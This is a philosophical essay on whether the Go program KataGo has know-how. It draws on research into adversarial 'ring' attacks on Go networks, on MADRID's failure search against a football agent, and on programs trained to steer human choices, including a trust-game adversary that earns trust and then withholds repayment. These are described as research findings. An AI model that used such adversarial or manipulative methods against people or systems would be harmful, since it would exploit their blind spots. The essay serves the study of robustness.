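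The transformer has the opposite problem, because its adversary took more than four times as much computing to train as the transformer did. Training a second transformer, which would win half the games, would have taken less. By this measure, the ring attack does not show that beating the transformer takes little computing. But the transformer misjudges rings much as KataGo does. The ratio is high because the transformer had little training and because the total includes the adversary's earlier training against KataGo. Refitting the adversary to the transformer took only about 73 per cent as much computing as the transformer's own training. Whether a player knows how to play should not depend on whether we count the adversary's earlier training.

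It is also hard to decide which training methods to consider. If we allow every possible method, one of them is a program that already contains a winning sequence against the victim and needs no training. We therefore have to exclude methods that build in the answer, and the result then depends on what attackers could know beforehand. The amount of training an attack needs is more useful as evidence. An attack that needs little training suggests that the weakness is not just one mistake at the end of an obscure sequence.

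### More time to think

Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve when the program gets more compute per move. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the program improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the program improves much more slowly against the adversary, extra search does less to repair the weakness than it normally does to improve play.

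By this test, none of their defended programs is strongly robust against the strongest adversaries. Extra search helps much more against the gift attack and the new adversary they trained after the nine rounds. Both attacks still expose mistakes an amateur would avoid, so a program can do fairly well by this standard without being human-robust.

The standard has some merit as a condition on know-how, because we don't usually deny that people know how to do something when they get it wrong only because they were rushed. But a perfect player who needed no search would not improve with more time, and that player surely knows how to play, so know-how can't require a particular rate of improvement. The rate is more useful as evidence of why a player fails. Against the adversary, the 2022 network won 2.7 per cent of its games with 4,096 visits and 28 per cent with ten million, about 2,400 times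 as many, so too little search explains some of its losses but not most of them.

### Weaknesses in a football program

Researchers have also begun to identify weaknesses in programs for other games. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, applies a method called MADRID to TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent, whereas MADRID searches for starting situations in which TiZero does badly.

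It divides the pitch into 160 areas according to where the ball is. For each area, it stores difficult situations paired with reference policies, which are other programs that can play the game. It then makes a small change to a stored situation and estimates TiZero's regret, meaning how much better the reference policy would do there than TiZero. If the regret is higher than before, the new situation replaces the old one. This produces a varied collection of failures from all over the pitch, including some that involve the offside rule.

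This resembles the test for human robustness, but with another program in place of the person, so nobody needs to ask an expert about each position. But if the reference policy shares TiZero's blind spot, the regret will be low and the method will miss the failure. For example, Leela Zero misjudges rings too, so it would be a poor reference for KataGo's judgement of them.

MADRID also places the players and the ball directly, whereas an adversary at Go has to reach a ring position through legal moves against KataGo's replies. High regret therefore shows that TiZero handles a situation badly, but not that an opponent could bring it about. The map of TiZero's failures is more useful for judging know-how. Failures that cluster around one rule or one area of the pitch suggest that the program has not learned something, while the same number scattered across the pitch could be the ordinary mistakes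 of an imperfect player.

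## Correcting mistakes: human experts and fixed programs

A person who loses to the ring attack can go over the game, work out what went wrong and defend against the next ring. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked could not learn from its losses in this way. Its weights never changed, so its early losses had no effect on how it played later, and it lost nearly all of a thousand games to the same adversary. If knowing how to do something includes learning from mistakes, this counts against KataGo however often it wins its other games.

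### Habit and intelligent capacity

Ryle used a difference of this kind to separate intelligence from habit. Habitual performances are copies of one another, but in intelligent practice "one performance is modified by its predecessors". An adult strolling along a pavement walks out of habit, without thinking about each step. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark has to think about what he is doing. He makes tests as he goes and is ready for emergencies. If he makes a mistake he tends not to repeat it, and if he finds a new trick that works he keeps using it.

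Ryle thinks that people acquire habits through drill, as when recruits learn to slope arms or children learn their multiplication tables. They acquire intelligent capacities through training, which also involves repetition but has the teacher use criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgement. For example, a soldier may be able to slope arms without thinking, but nobody expects him to read a map that way.

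KataGo's repetitive self-play did not produce a habit in Ryle's sense. A habit such as smoking takes nearly the same form every time, whereas know-how shows itself in an indefinite variety of ways. KataGo finds strong moves in positions that have never occurred before. Its good moves also pass most of the tests in Ryle's example of a drunkard at a chessboard who happens to make the one move that upsets his opponent's plan. Spectators attribute the move to luck if he would be unlikely to repeat it in the same situation, would not applaud it in another player and could not explain it. KataGo would usually repeat its good moves, and its network rates them highly whichever side is to play. It cannot explain them, but Ryle allows that a wit may know how to make jokes without being able to give a recipe.

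KataGo does worse by the standard of another example, in which a soldier hits the bull's-eye and we want to know whether it was luck or skill. If he is a good shot, he can hit on or near the bull's-eye again even if the wind strengthens or the target moves. If his second shot goes wide, his next few will probably land closer to the centre. KataGo's defence against rings does not improve, however many games it plays.

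But it would be too strict to say that players must still be learning to know how to play. A Go professional who lost the ability to form lasting memories after an illness might play as well as ever but forget each game afterward, so a trap that worked on her today would work again tomorrow. She would surely still know how to play Go. A flawless program with fixed weights would learn nothing from its games either, and we have been assuming that such a program would know how to play.

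A more reasonable requirement for knowing how to play well is that players notice and repair their mistakes *during* a game, or at least the mistakes competent players would notice. The professional with amnesia still does this, and a flawless program has no mistakes to repair.

### Skill as control

Some philosophers make this kind of correction central to skill. Fridland (2014), in *They've lost control*, argues that a theory of skill has to explain control, meaning exactly how a skilled performer adjusts and guides her actions. A gymnast on a beam has no opponent, but she still has to deal with small variations in the surface and correct her own wobbles. Fridland accepts that a driver can be in control of a car rolling downhill without steering all the time, but the driver must be able to intervene and will have to turn the wheel at many points.

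Fridland distinguishes three kinds of control. *How to be Skilful*, a reply to her paper, illustrates them with examples from sport. Strategic control consists of the goals and plans that guide a performance. A tennis player might notice that her opponent's backhand is faltering and keep playing to it. Control of attention picks out the features of a situation that matter. For example, a hockey player deciding whether to pass notices that her teammate is badly placed. Motor control makes the tiny, rapid adjustments that keep a movement on course.

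*How to be Skilful* objects that this account fits only bodily skills. Poets, comedians and scholars are skilled too, but not mainly because of how they move. Go players are like them, since a clumsy player can place a stone as effectively as a graceful one. The reply keeps the more general idea that skilled people can respond to whatever threatens to disrupt their performance.

KataGo has considerable control in this broader sense. When the opponent makes an unexpected move, it searches again from the new position, and it drops a plan if the replies to it look too strong. The policy head plays a role similar to attention, because it determines which moves the search examines first. Against rings, however, KataGo usually gives no sign of recognising the danger until it is too late. A driver who can't tell that her car is drifting won't steer it back, however good she is at steering. Human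 champions also lose games through mistakes they notice too late, but an ordinary amateur would seldom have noticed those mistakes in time.

Fridland also has a stricter requirement for skills, which she defines as abilities that people have refined through effortful attention to those very abilities. Getting better with experience is not enough. KataGo improved enormously through self-play, but its training adjusted the weights automatically, and it is hard to see what could count as KataGo paying attention to its own ability. On this definition KataGo has no skill at Go, but neither would a flawless program trained in the same way. Skill in this sense is also narrower than know-how, since most people who know how to open a door have never made an effort to get better at it.

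### What a thousand losses add

If a person lost to the same trick a thousand times, we would conclude that they could not deal with it and that they could not learn. We already knew that KataGo could not learn from these games, because its developers stopped its training when they saved the network, before the first game began.

The thousand games are still useful because they show that the weakness is systematic. But they measure only one fault, though very precisely. The professional with amnesia could also lose to the same trap a thousand times, and we would not hold the repetition against her. We might hold it against her that she fell for the trap at all, if a beginner could have seen it.

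The objection that KataGo never learns adds little to the objection that it misjudges rings. It matters more as a difference between KataGo and ordinary people, though KataGo's defenders reply that people have lasting blind spots too.

### Steering people's choices

In a familiar visual illusion, two lines of equal length can look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Psychologists have also tested people with the methods that researchers use to attack programs.

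Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained adversarial programs to steer human choices. Training an adversary directly against people would have been too slow and needed too many trials, so they first recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions and trained a neural network to predict their choices. They then froze this model, trained an adversary against it, and tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

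In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, but it was designed to get people to choose one square, the target. Dezfouli and colleagues built their model from the choices of 484 people and tested the adversary on another 157, who chose the target 70 per cent of the time.

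The researchers found that the adversary used a simple method, which began by assigning many rewards to the target square. Once a person had settled on the target, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it, which used up those rewards without the person seeing them. If the person started choosing the other square, the adversary briefly assigned rewards to the target more often.

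The second task tested whether people could hold back a response. They had to press the space bar when they saw one shape, which appeared in 90 per cent of the 350 trials, and do nothing when they saw the other. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and had no access to people's responses. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, where people had tended to make more mistakes. The 139 people who faced it averaged 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

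The last task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round a person received 20 units of money and could give some to a trustee, played by the adversary. The experimenters tripled the gift, and the trustee chose how much to pay back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible. It paid back a lot in the early rounds to gain people's trust, then less and less, and nothing in the final round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that chose its repayments at random. They trained another adversary to make the two players' earnings as equal as possible, and it also succeeded.

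These experiments show that a program can find and exploit regularities in how people choose. They are weaker evidence that people have blind spots like KataGo's. In the first task, people could not see where the rewards were, so it was sensible to prefer the square that had rewarded them. KataGo, by contrast, receives the position of every stone in the ring. The space bar task is a closer parallel, because people knew the rule and could see the shape, but the adversary raised their error rate only from about 2.7 to 3.3 per cent of trials. A rise that small could still matter at Go, where one mistake may decide the game. The experiments also did not test experts at something they had spent years learning.

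### Images that sway people and networks

Researchers can make an image-recognition network misclassify a picture of an elephant as a clock by changing the picture so slightly that people dismiss the change as noise. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) asked whether the same changes affect people.

Researchers first showed altered images very briefly to 38 people, who had to choose between the true category, such as dog, and the one the alteration was meant to suggest, such as cat. Their error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than when the researchers turned the same alteration upside down before adding it to the image. But these alterations were fairly large, so they may have caused errors just by covering up useful parts of the picture.

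The later experiments used smaller alterations and gave people as long as they liked. In the most informative one, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, for instance an omelette. The researchers had altered one version to make networks classify it as a cat and the other to make them classify it as something else, such as a truck. They asked people which version looked more like a cat or, in other blocks of trials, more like a truck. People answered the two questions differently for the same pair, so they were not just choosing the clearer or less distorted picture. Across all strengths of alteration, their choices matched the networks' classifications 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

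With the weakest alteration, which changed the brightness of each colour by at most 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, people chose the predicted version 52 per cent of the time. A network that was not used to create the alterations chose it 85.3 per cent of the time. People made relatively few errors when asked to name what was in an altered picture. They could tell that it was an omelette, even if one omelette seemed slightly more catlike than the other.

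*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* questions an earlier experiment in which people often guessed what a network would call a strange image. If a network labels an orange curve a volcano, people may pick "volcano" from a list merely because the other words fit even less well, so the critics offered alternatives that also suited the curve, such as "table lamp" and "missile". Veerabadran and colleagues avoid much of this problem by asking two different questions about the same pair of images. The effect they found is real but small, and they give several reasons why people might be harder to fool. Human vision, for example, learns from a richer environment than a collection of photographs and serves many purposes besides naming things.

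### How fair is the comparison?

The comparison is unfair to KataGo because nobody can practise against a frozen copy of a human champion. Dezfouli and colleagues had to attack a model of what other people had done. That model chose the target 76.4 per cent of the time, but the adversary was less effective against real people. Such attacks can also be very specific. The adversary that steered people was nearly useless against a simple learning algorithm, which chose the target only 55.2 per cent of the time on the same task. An attack on one particular champion might therefore need a far better model of that champion than anyone could build from a few thousand game records.

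Looking only at whether each side can be fooled makes the comparison unfair to people in a different way, because people who are fooled can usually do something about it afterwards. Tseng and colleagues point out that humans understand the cyclic attack and can easily tell novices how to defend against it. A novice needs only to be told to capture the stones inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties.

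A sentence like this probably works only on someone who already has most of the know-how. Fridland mentions a yoga student who knows that her knee should be at a right angle and can put it there, but who needs a lot of practice to do it precisely. Telling her again won't help. A novice at Go, by contrast, can already count liberties, and the advice only directs her attention to the group that needs counting. *How to be Skilful* similarly argues that verbal cues can direct a performer's attention to the right part of a situation while she is acting.

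KataGo can't process a sentence of advice, so its never having benefited from one isn't evidence against it. The nearest equivalent is a set of training examples. These helped, but the retrained networks still lost to rings that differed from those they had trained on, so KataGo seems to have lacked more than a hint about where to look.

Perhaps a champion has a blind spot that no advice would remove, just as measuring the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion does not make them look equal. Neither study of human vulnerability reports what happened when people learned how the trick worked. But someone who knows about the illusion can use a ruler and act on the measurement instead of how the lines look. Likewise, a champion who knew that she misjudged a certain shape could stop and count whenever she saw it. The fixed network has no second method to use when its first is unreliable.

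### Which system is being judged?

Some of these differences depend on what we count as KataGo. Ryle might not have credited any part of the program with know-how. He says that we don't call the clock or the circus seal intelligent, and that we reserve the word for the people responsible for their performances. For KataGo, these would be David Wu and the other developers. But knowing how to make a clock is different from knowing how to keep time. Similarly, Wu knows how to build a Go program but may not know how to play the moves it finds. If only people can have know-how, nobody knows how to play as KataGo does.

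If a program can have know-how, the smallest part that might have it is the trained network on its own. The network judges each position once and cannot check its judgement before it moves. It lost to the attack every time, and it is the weakest candidate if know-how requires players to notice and repair their own mistakes.

The network with search does better, because search can correct the network's initial evaluation of a move. Ryle's phrase "ready to detect and correct lapses" fits this fairly well, even though the correction happens before KataGo puts a stone on the board. However, the search relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. It can correct a misjudgement only if it looks far enough ahead to reach positions where the network's evaluation reflects the consequences. This candidate therefore knows how to correct many of its mistakes, but not its misjudgement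 of rings, since even a very long search can fail to save one.

The know-how might belong to a larger system: the ongoing retraining project, including its developers, its computers and the Go players who send in difficult positions. This system learns from defeat, unlike any single network. But it relied mostly on people to notice weaknesses. Researchers discovered the attack, and Wu chose the first practice positions.

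A player can need a teacher and still count as a learner, since Ryle's pupils also improve through criticism and example. But pupils are supposed to apply the lesson to new cases by their own judgement, and the retrained networks did this only to a limited extent. Tseng and colleagues got much the same result when they let an adversary choose the lessons automatically. If we count the retraining as part of KataGo, then KataGo can learn, but only slowly and narrowly.

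Counting the developers' corrections as part of the program's know-how also changes the question. Someone who asks whether their opponent knows how to play Go wants to know about whatever is choosing the moves, which is the network with its search. A student's teachers may correct her next week, but she does not yet know what they will teach her. Similarly, a downloaded copy of KataGo gains nothing when its developers correct a later network, and it would play exactly as it does now if the project closed tomorrow.

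## What exactly the program may be said to know how to do

"KataGo knows how to play Go" can mean that it makes legal moves, that it plays well against ordinary opponents, that it can tell which groups are alive, or that it can beat anyone. Each claim needs different evidence, and people who disagree about KataGo often have different claims in mind.

If KataGo knows anything, it knows how to make legal moves. This is a small achievement, because its developers built the rules into the software. Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, notes that DeepMind did the same with its programs. Legal play also guarantees very little. In the gift attack, KataGo never breaks the superko rule, but it gives away two stones without accounting for the move the rule will then forbid.

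KataGo almost certainly knows how to play well against ordinary opponents. The best player in the world needed two extra stones to compete with it. It loses to people who use the ring attack, but they are not ordinary opponents, so those losses don't count against this claim. Go programs have also had weaknesses that matter in ordinary games. Besides the flying dagger opening, Wang mentions the ladder, a zigzag chase across the board that beginners soon learn to read. Developers have since found specific fixes for both.

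The evidence that KataGo can tell living groups from dead ones is mixed. It could not win as it does without judging most groups correctly, but the networks researchers have tested misjudge large rings. Wu compares the suspected fault in counting liberties to a common programming mistake, in which a routine follows links from place to place without checking where it has already been.

In the same discussion, one commenter concluded that KataGo had learned a concept very close to liberties but different. Another thought it still fair to say that KataGo had "almost learned" the real concept. The retraining results favour the first description, because a network that had almost learned the concept should have needed only a few examples to finish learning it.

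No player, not even a perfect one, knows how to beat every opponent. The claim that KataGo knows how to beat any human is more reasonable, but it is false of both the network that Wang and colleagues attacked and the later one that Pelrine beat.

### Knowing in part and knowing better

It sounds natural to say that KataGo knows *for the most part* how to judge groups. Ryle noticed that we do not talk about single facts this way. A boy can know in part how to do something, but he either knows that Sussex is an English county or he doesn't. Critics of intellectualism argue from this that know-how cannot be knowledge of a fact, because only know-how comes in degrees.

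Pavese (2017), in *Know-How and Gradability*, replies that the way we talk is misleading here. Someone may know only part of the answer to how to do something, as when Carla knows in part how to fix a sink. Or someone may know a better answer than others do. If each student in a class has found exactly one way to solve a problem, and Mary's is the most elegant, Mary knows how to solve it better than the others, although they can all solve the whole problem. In both cases, knowledge of each fact can still be all or nothing. Pavese adds that people also know in part *where* to find good groceries, so partial knowledge is not unique to know-how.

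Her distinction is useful here whether or not it saves intellectualism. KataGo knows how to play Go better than Shin Jin-seo does, even though a competent amateur knows how to do a part of it that KataGo does not. Similarly, a brilliant chef who never learned to make pastry may know how to cook better than a neighbour who makes good pastry. The comparison understates KataGo's weakness, though, because a chef can leave pastry off the menu, whereas a Go player cannot control what the opponent tries to build.

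The view that know-how comes in degrees also makes sense of how KataGo learned. Aristotle raised the puzzle that people learn to write by writing, but it seems that they must already know how to write in order to do it. In *The Puzzle of Learning by Doing and the Gradability of Knowledge-How*, Piñeros Glasscock argues that the best solution is to accept that know-how comes in degrees, so a beginner can practise with the little they have and gain more. KataGo started with random moves and improved over a vast number of games, and it would be arbitrary to pick one of them as the game in which it began to know how to play.

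Zhang (2022), in *Gradable know-how*, thinks that Pavese has overlooked another way know-how varies. Zhang imagines four species that know the same facts about a method of hitting a baseball. One species has no arms and never hits the ball. Another has weak arms, and even its best batters succeed only 12 per cent of the time. The best human batters succeed about 40 per cent of the time, and those of a stronger species more than 87. Zhang holds that the four species know how to hit baseballs to different degrees, which depend on how reliable we should expect someone to be as a member of their group. On this view, the pianist who lost her arms still knows how to play because human beings normally have arms.

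An intellectualist might answer that the stronger batters simply have stronger arms. This answer would be less convincing for KataGo. More search makes it more reliable, but searching is part of how it chooses a move, so we cannot set it aside as mere strength. Zhang's own account is hard to apply because KataGo has no obvious comparison group. Zhang lets context determine which group matters. KataGo's handling of rings looks normal compared with that of other Go programs, but very poor compared with that of human players.

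Zhang also shows that whether someone knows how to do a task depends heavily on how the task is described. A mathematician may know how to calculate the 100,000th digit of π, but not how to calculate it within 12 seconds. Likewise, KataGo may know how to play Go well without knowing how to play well against someone who has studied rings. When a speaker leaves out such details, listeners fill them in from the purpose of the conversation, so the student with games to review and the person betting on KataGo can give different answers without contradicting each other. But the tested networks don't know how to save large rings in general, whatever the purpose of the conversation.

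### Does one error spoil the method?

Intellectualists hold that knowing how to do something is, as Pavese puts it elsewhere, knowing a true answer to the question of how one could do it oneself. For KataGo, the answer would be its whole way of choosing moves, including its network and its search. This is a true answer to how KataGo could beat ordinary opponents, but a false answer to how it could reliably beat every human. Since nobody can know something false, KataGo may know how to do the first but not the second.

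Judging groups is a harder case because the mistake is in the method itself. Suppose KataGo relies on a general rule about liberties that is false for rings. A strict critic could say that a false rule is not knowledge, and that KataGo therefore doesn't know how to judge even the groups it gets right.

This seems too strict, because a mistake can limit someone's know-how without removing all of it. A woman who believes that every fourth year is a leap year is wrong about years such as 1900 and 2100, which are divisible by 100 but not by 400. But her rule gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099. Hardly anyone would deny that she knows that 2028 is a leap year, or that she knows how to work out whether any year in her own lifetime is one.

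Someone who thinks every fourth year is a leap year would seem to know nothing about leap years if an examiner asked her only about 1700, 1800 and 1900. The cyclic adversary similarly tests KataGo on positions it misjudges. But nobody can make 2100 arrive early to expose her error, whereas a Go opponent can set up a ring of stones to exploit KataGo's. This kind of error therefore weakens the claim that KataGo knows how to play more than the claim that it knows how to judge ordinary groups.

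Intellectualists must still be careful about which fact they say the program knows. We cannot say that KataGo knows its method works *except on large rings*, because it remains confident when it encounters one. It would have to know only that this is a way to judge groups, which can be true even if the method has exceptions. How many exceptions are acceptable depends on what counts as normal conditions, so intellectualists face the same difficulty as Hawley.

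It is also uncertain whether a neural network contains anything an intellectualist could call knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, suggests that tacit knowledge is a promising way to describe what networks learn, because a system can have it without containing explicit rules, but also reports an argument by the philosopher Martin Davies that neural networks do not meet the conditions for tacit knowledge. Researchers would have good evidence that KataGo tacitly knows a rule about liberties if they found a part of the network that it uses to judge many different groups, and altering that part changed all those judgements, but nobody has yet reported such a finding.

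### The dispute over "superhuman"

Players and researchers have mostly argued about whether the programs are "superhuman", rather than whether they know how to play. The LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* originally described Go as "un-solved". Readers objected that solving a game means working out the result of perfect play, which nobody had done for Go, and the writer changed the title. The post still argued that the best programs are not superhuman if strong human players can reliably beat them.

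One reader replied that people were only carrying out a strategy that took a computer a great deal of processing to find. The writer compared this to preparing for a chess game against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. If a player used a computer to find a flaw in one of Carlsen's favourite openings and then won, we would say that the player had beaten him. The writer added that nobody can memorise an enormous tree of winning moves, so the computer has to supply an idea that a person can learn and apply in new positions. Learning such ideas is a large part of learning chess.

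This is a good reply in Pelrine's case, since he had to adapt the plan to each game. The writer also expects that only a very strong player could exploit any flaw in Carlsen's play, which is plausible but untested.

Two experts on these programs now qualify the word "superhuman". In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Adam Gleave, who helped develop the attacks, says he has wrestled with the question and that his team has started to say "typically superhuman". Wu describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

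Wu's second phrase makes most sense as a claim about positions, since human champions would also lose to the strongest possible opponent. KataGo plays worse than an amateur in the positions it handles worst. As far as anyone knows, human champions don't play worse than amateurs in any recognisable kind of position.

The writer of the post could accept both qualified descriptions and still refuse to call KataGo simply "superhuman". The two sides agree about the results but disagree about how much the exceptions matter. Even if KataGo isn't superhuman, it could still know how to play Go, since nearly everyone who knows how to play would lose to a professional.

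### Can a program play Go at all?

Lyre asks the more basic question of whether AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, plays Go at all. One reason for doubt is that a program may manipulate symbols without any contact with the things they stand for. But Lyre points out that a Go stone, unlike the word "tree", does not stand for anything. Its meaning comes from its role in the game, which the rules determine. A program that has learned these roles has everything essential to the stones' meaning *within* the game.

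The ring attack complicates this favourable part of Lyre's argument. If Wu is right about how KataGo counts liberties, the roles it has learned match the real ones in most positions but not all.

Lyre's doubt about AlphaGo comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined a god creating an exact copy of part of England that exists for only two minutes. One man in it does just what an English mathematician does when calculating. According to Lyre, Wittgenstein held that the man is not calculating, because he takes part in no practice of mathematics. Games need a public practice too, since without one nobody could check whether a player was following the rules. On this view, AlphaGo does not play Go, because it takes no part in the shared practice of the game.

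This objection would apply equally to a flawless program, so brittleness makes no difference to it. It is also weaker for KataGo than it was for AlphaGo. KataGo plays on public servers, people use it to study their games, and Go players have sent in positions that it misjudged so that later networks could train on them. This gives it at least a small place in the practice, with other players correcting its mistakes. (Lyre allows that a future program could become a real part of a language community.)

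Wittgenstein argued that no finite number of cases settles which rule someone is following. KataGo's training is a concrete example. Its early games fitted a faulty way of counting liberties almost as well as the correct way. Only its play in ring positions revealed that it had not learned the correct way.

*Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) draws on Ryle to argue that neural networks have know-how, and includes superhuman Go among its examples. People often cannot explain how they do what they do well, so the fact that nobody can fully explain how a network does something does not show that it lacks know-how. We find out whether a girl knows how to play chess by challenging her to a game, and if she trounces us, we are satisfied that she does.

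This may be the best argument for crediting KataGo with know-how, because it applies the same test to programs as to people. But a challenge tests only what the challenger thinks of trying, and KataGo passed such tests for years before anyone tried building a ring.

"Deep Learning and Knowledge" contrasts know-how with knowledge that has a rationale, which in science means an explanation that also shows where a rule stops working. In an example it borrows from Leibniz, the Greeks and Romans had always seen day turn to night within 24 hours, but they would have been wrong to conclude that this happens everywhere, because it fails in the far north. Astronomers can explain why. KataGo is in the same position as the Greeks and Romans. Its way of judging groups worked in nearly all the games it had played, but it had no explanation from which to predict the exceptions. So it could know how to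 play while lacking the kind of knowledge it needed to anticipate the problem with rings.

Recent philosophical work on whether AI systems know anything is mostly about language models. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) follows Ryle in explaining intelligence by observable dispositions and the mastery of procedures, and concludes that language models have what he called "intellectual powers". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the opposing view of Goddu and colleagues that these models "don't know anything" in the human sense, because they generate language without a grounded grasp of meaning or truth. This objection is much weaker for Go programs, since the stones refer to nothing outside the game and the result shows whether the moves worked.

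The same overview describes van Rooij and Guest's warning that researchers may mistake success at a particular task for evidence of human-like thinking. That warning applies to Go. The LessWrong post's writer had been "utterly certain" that strong programs had a robust grasp of concepts such as liberties, because human players need that grasp to become strong.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that artificial agents can have knowing-that without knowing-how, and the reverse. Skilled craftspeople who cannot explain what they do offer no explanation, whereas a language model explains its answers fluently whether or not the explanation matches how it reached them. Like the craftspeople, KataGo explains nothing, but it does estimate its chance of winning, and in the games it lost to the ring attack this estimate was as misleading as a fluent but false explanation.

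### What people learn from KataGo

In *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, Stuart argues that no current or near-future algorithm has the kind of understanding that consists in having skills. Skills differ from other abilities partly because people have some cognitive control over when they use them. KataGo seems to lack this control, since it has no second way of judging a group to fall back on. Stuart still thinks that people can use algorithms to increase their own skills.

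Go players have been learning from programs for years. If professionals play better after studying a program's moves, that might suggest the program knows how to play. *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?*, a blog post by REINS, a research project on responsible intelligent systems, raised an early objection. Human knowledge of Go is largely explicit, in that people discuss it and write it down, whereas AlphaGo's knowledge was entirely implicit, and people could get at it only by playing against the program. Players can now also have KataGo evaluate any position they give it, but they still have to work out for themselves why a move is good.

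In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked for the influence of programs in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They used KataGo to predict which player would end up controlling each point on the board. They then added a stone at a random empty point and recorded how the predictions changed, repeating this many times for each position. From these changes they calculated the position's "strategic tension", which is high when a single move can affect several groups and disputed areas.

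Tension in professional games peaked between 2016 and 2019, just after AlphaGo's victory, and then settled at a higher level than before. Cerioli and colleagues also compared how far apart successive moves were and how many stones the players captured. By both measures, professionals' play had become more like that of the strongest programs.

General improvement is unlikely to explain the increase, because stronger human players usually have less tension in their games than weaker ones. But the increase began around 2008, when programs were still much weaker than professionals, and the study compares periods rather than players who did and did not train with programs. It is therefore suggestive evidence that professionals learned this style from programs. Using KataGo for the measurements is a smaller worry. Both KataGo and Leela Zero, which the researchers used to check KataGo's predictions,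 misjudge rings, but large rings are too rare in professional games to affect the averages much.

People can learn from things that know nothing, as a sailor learns about currents by watching driftwood, so even if professionals did learn from programs, that alone would not show that the programs know how to play. The argument from teaching is stronger when players adopt KataGo's moves and then win with them against good opponents, because those wins are independent evidence that the moves are good in the kinds of position that players study. The wins support the claim that KataGo knows how to play well in ordinary games, but they do not support its judgement of rings, a subject on which people have mostly taught KataGo.

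Cerioli and colleagues warn that learners may copy a program's output and stop reasoning for themselves. If a student used the old KataGo network to evaluate a game in which her large ring was about to die, it might give her a 99 per cent chance of winning, and she would judge the position better by counting the liberties.
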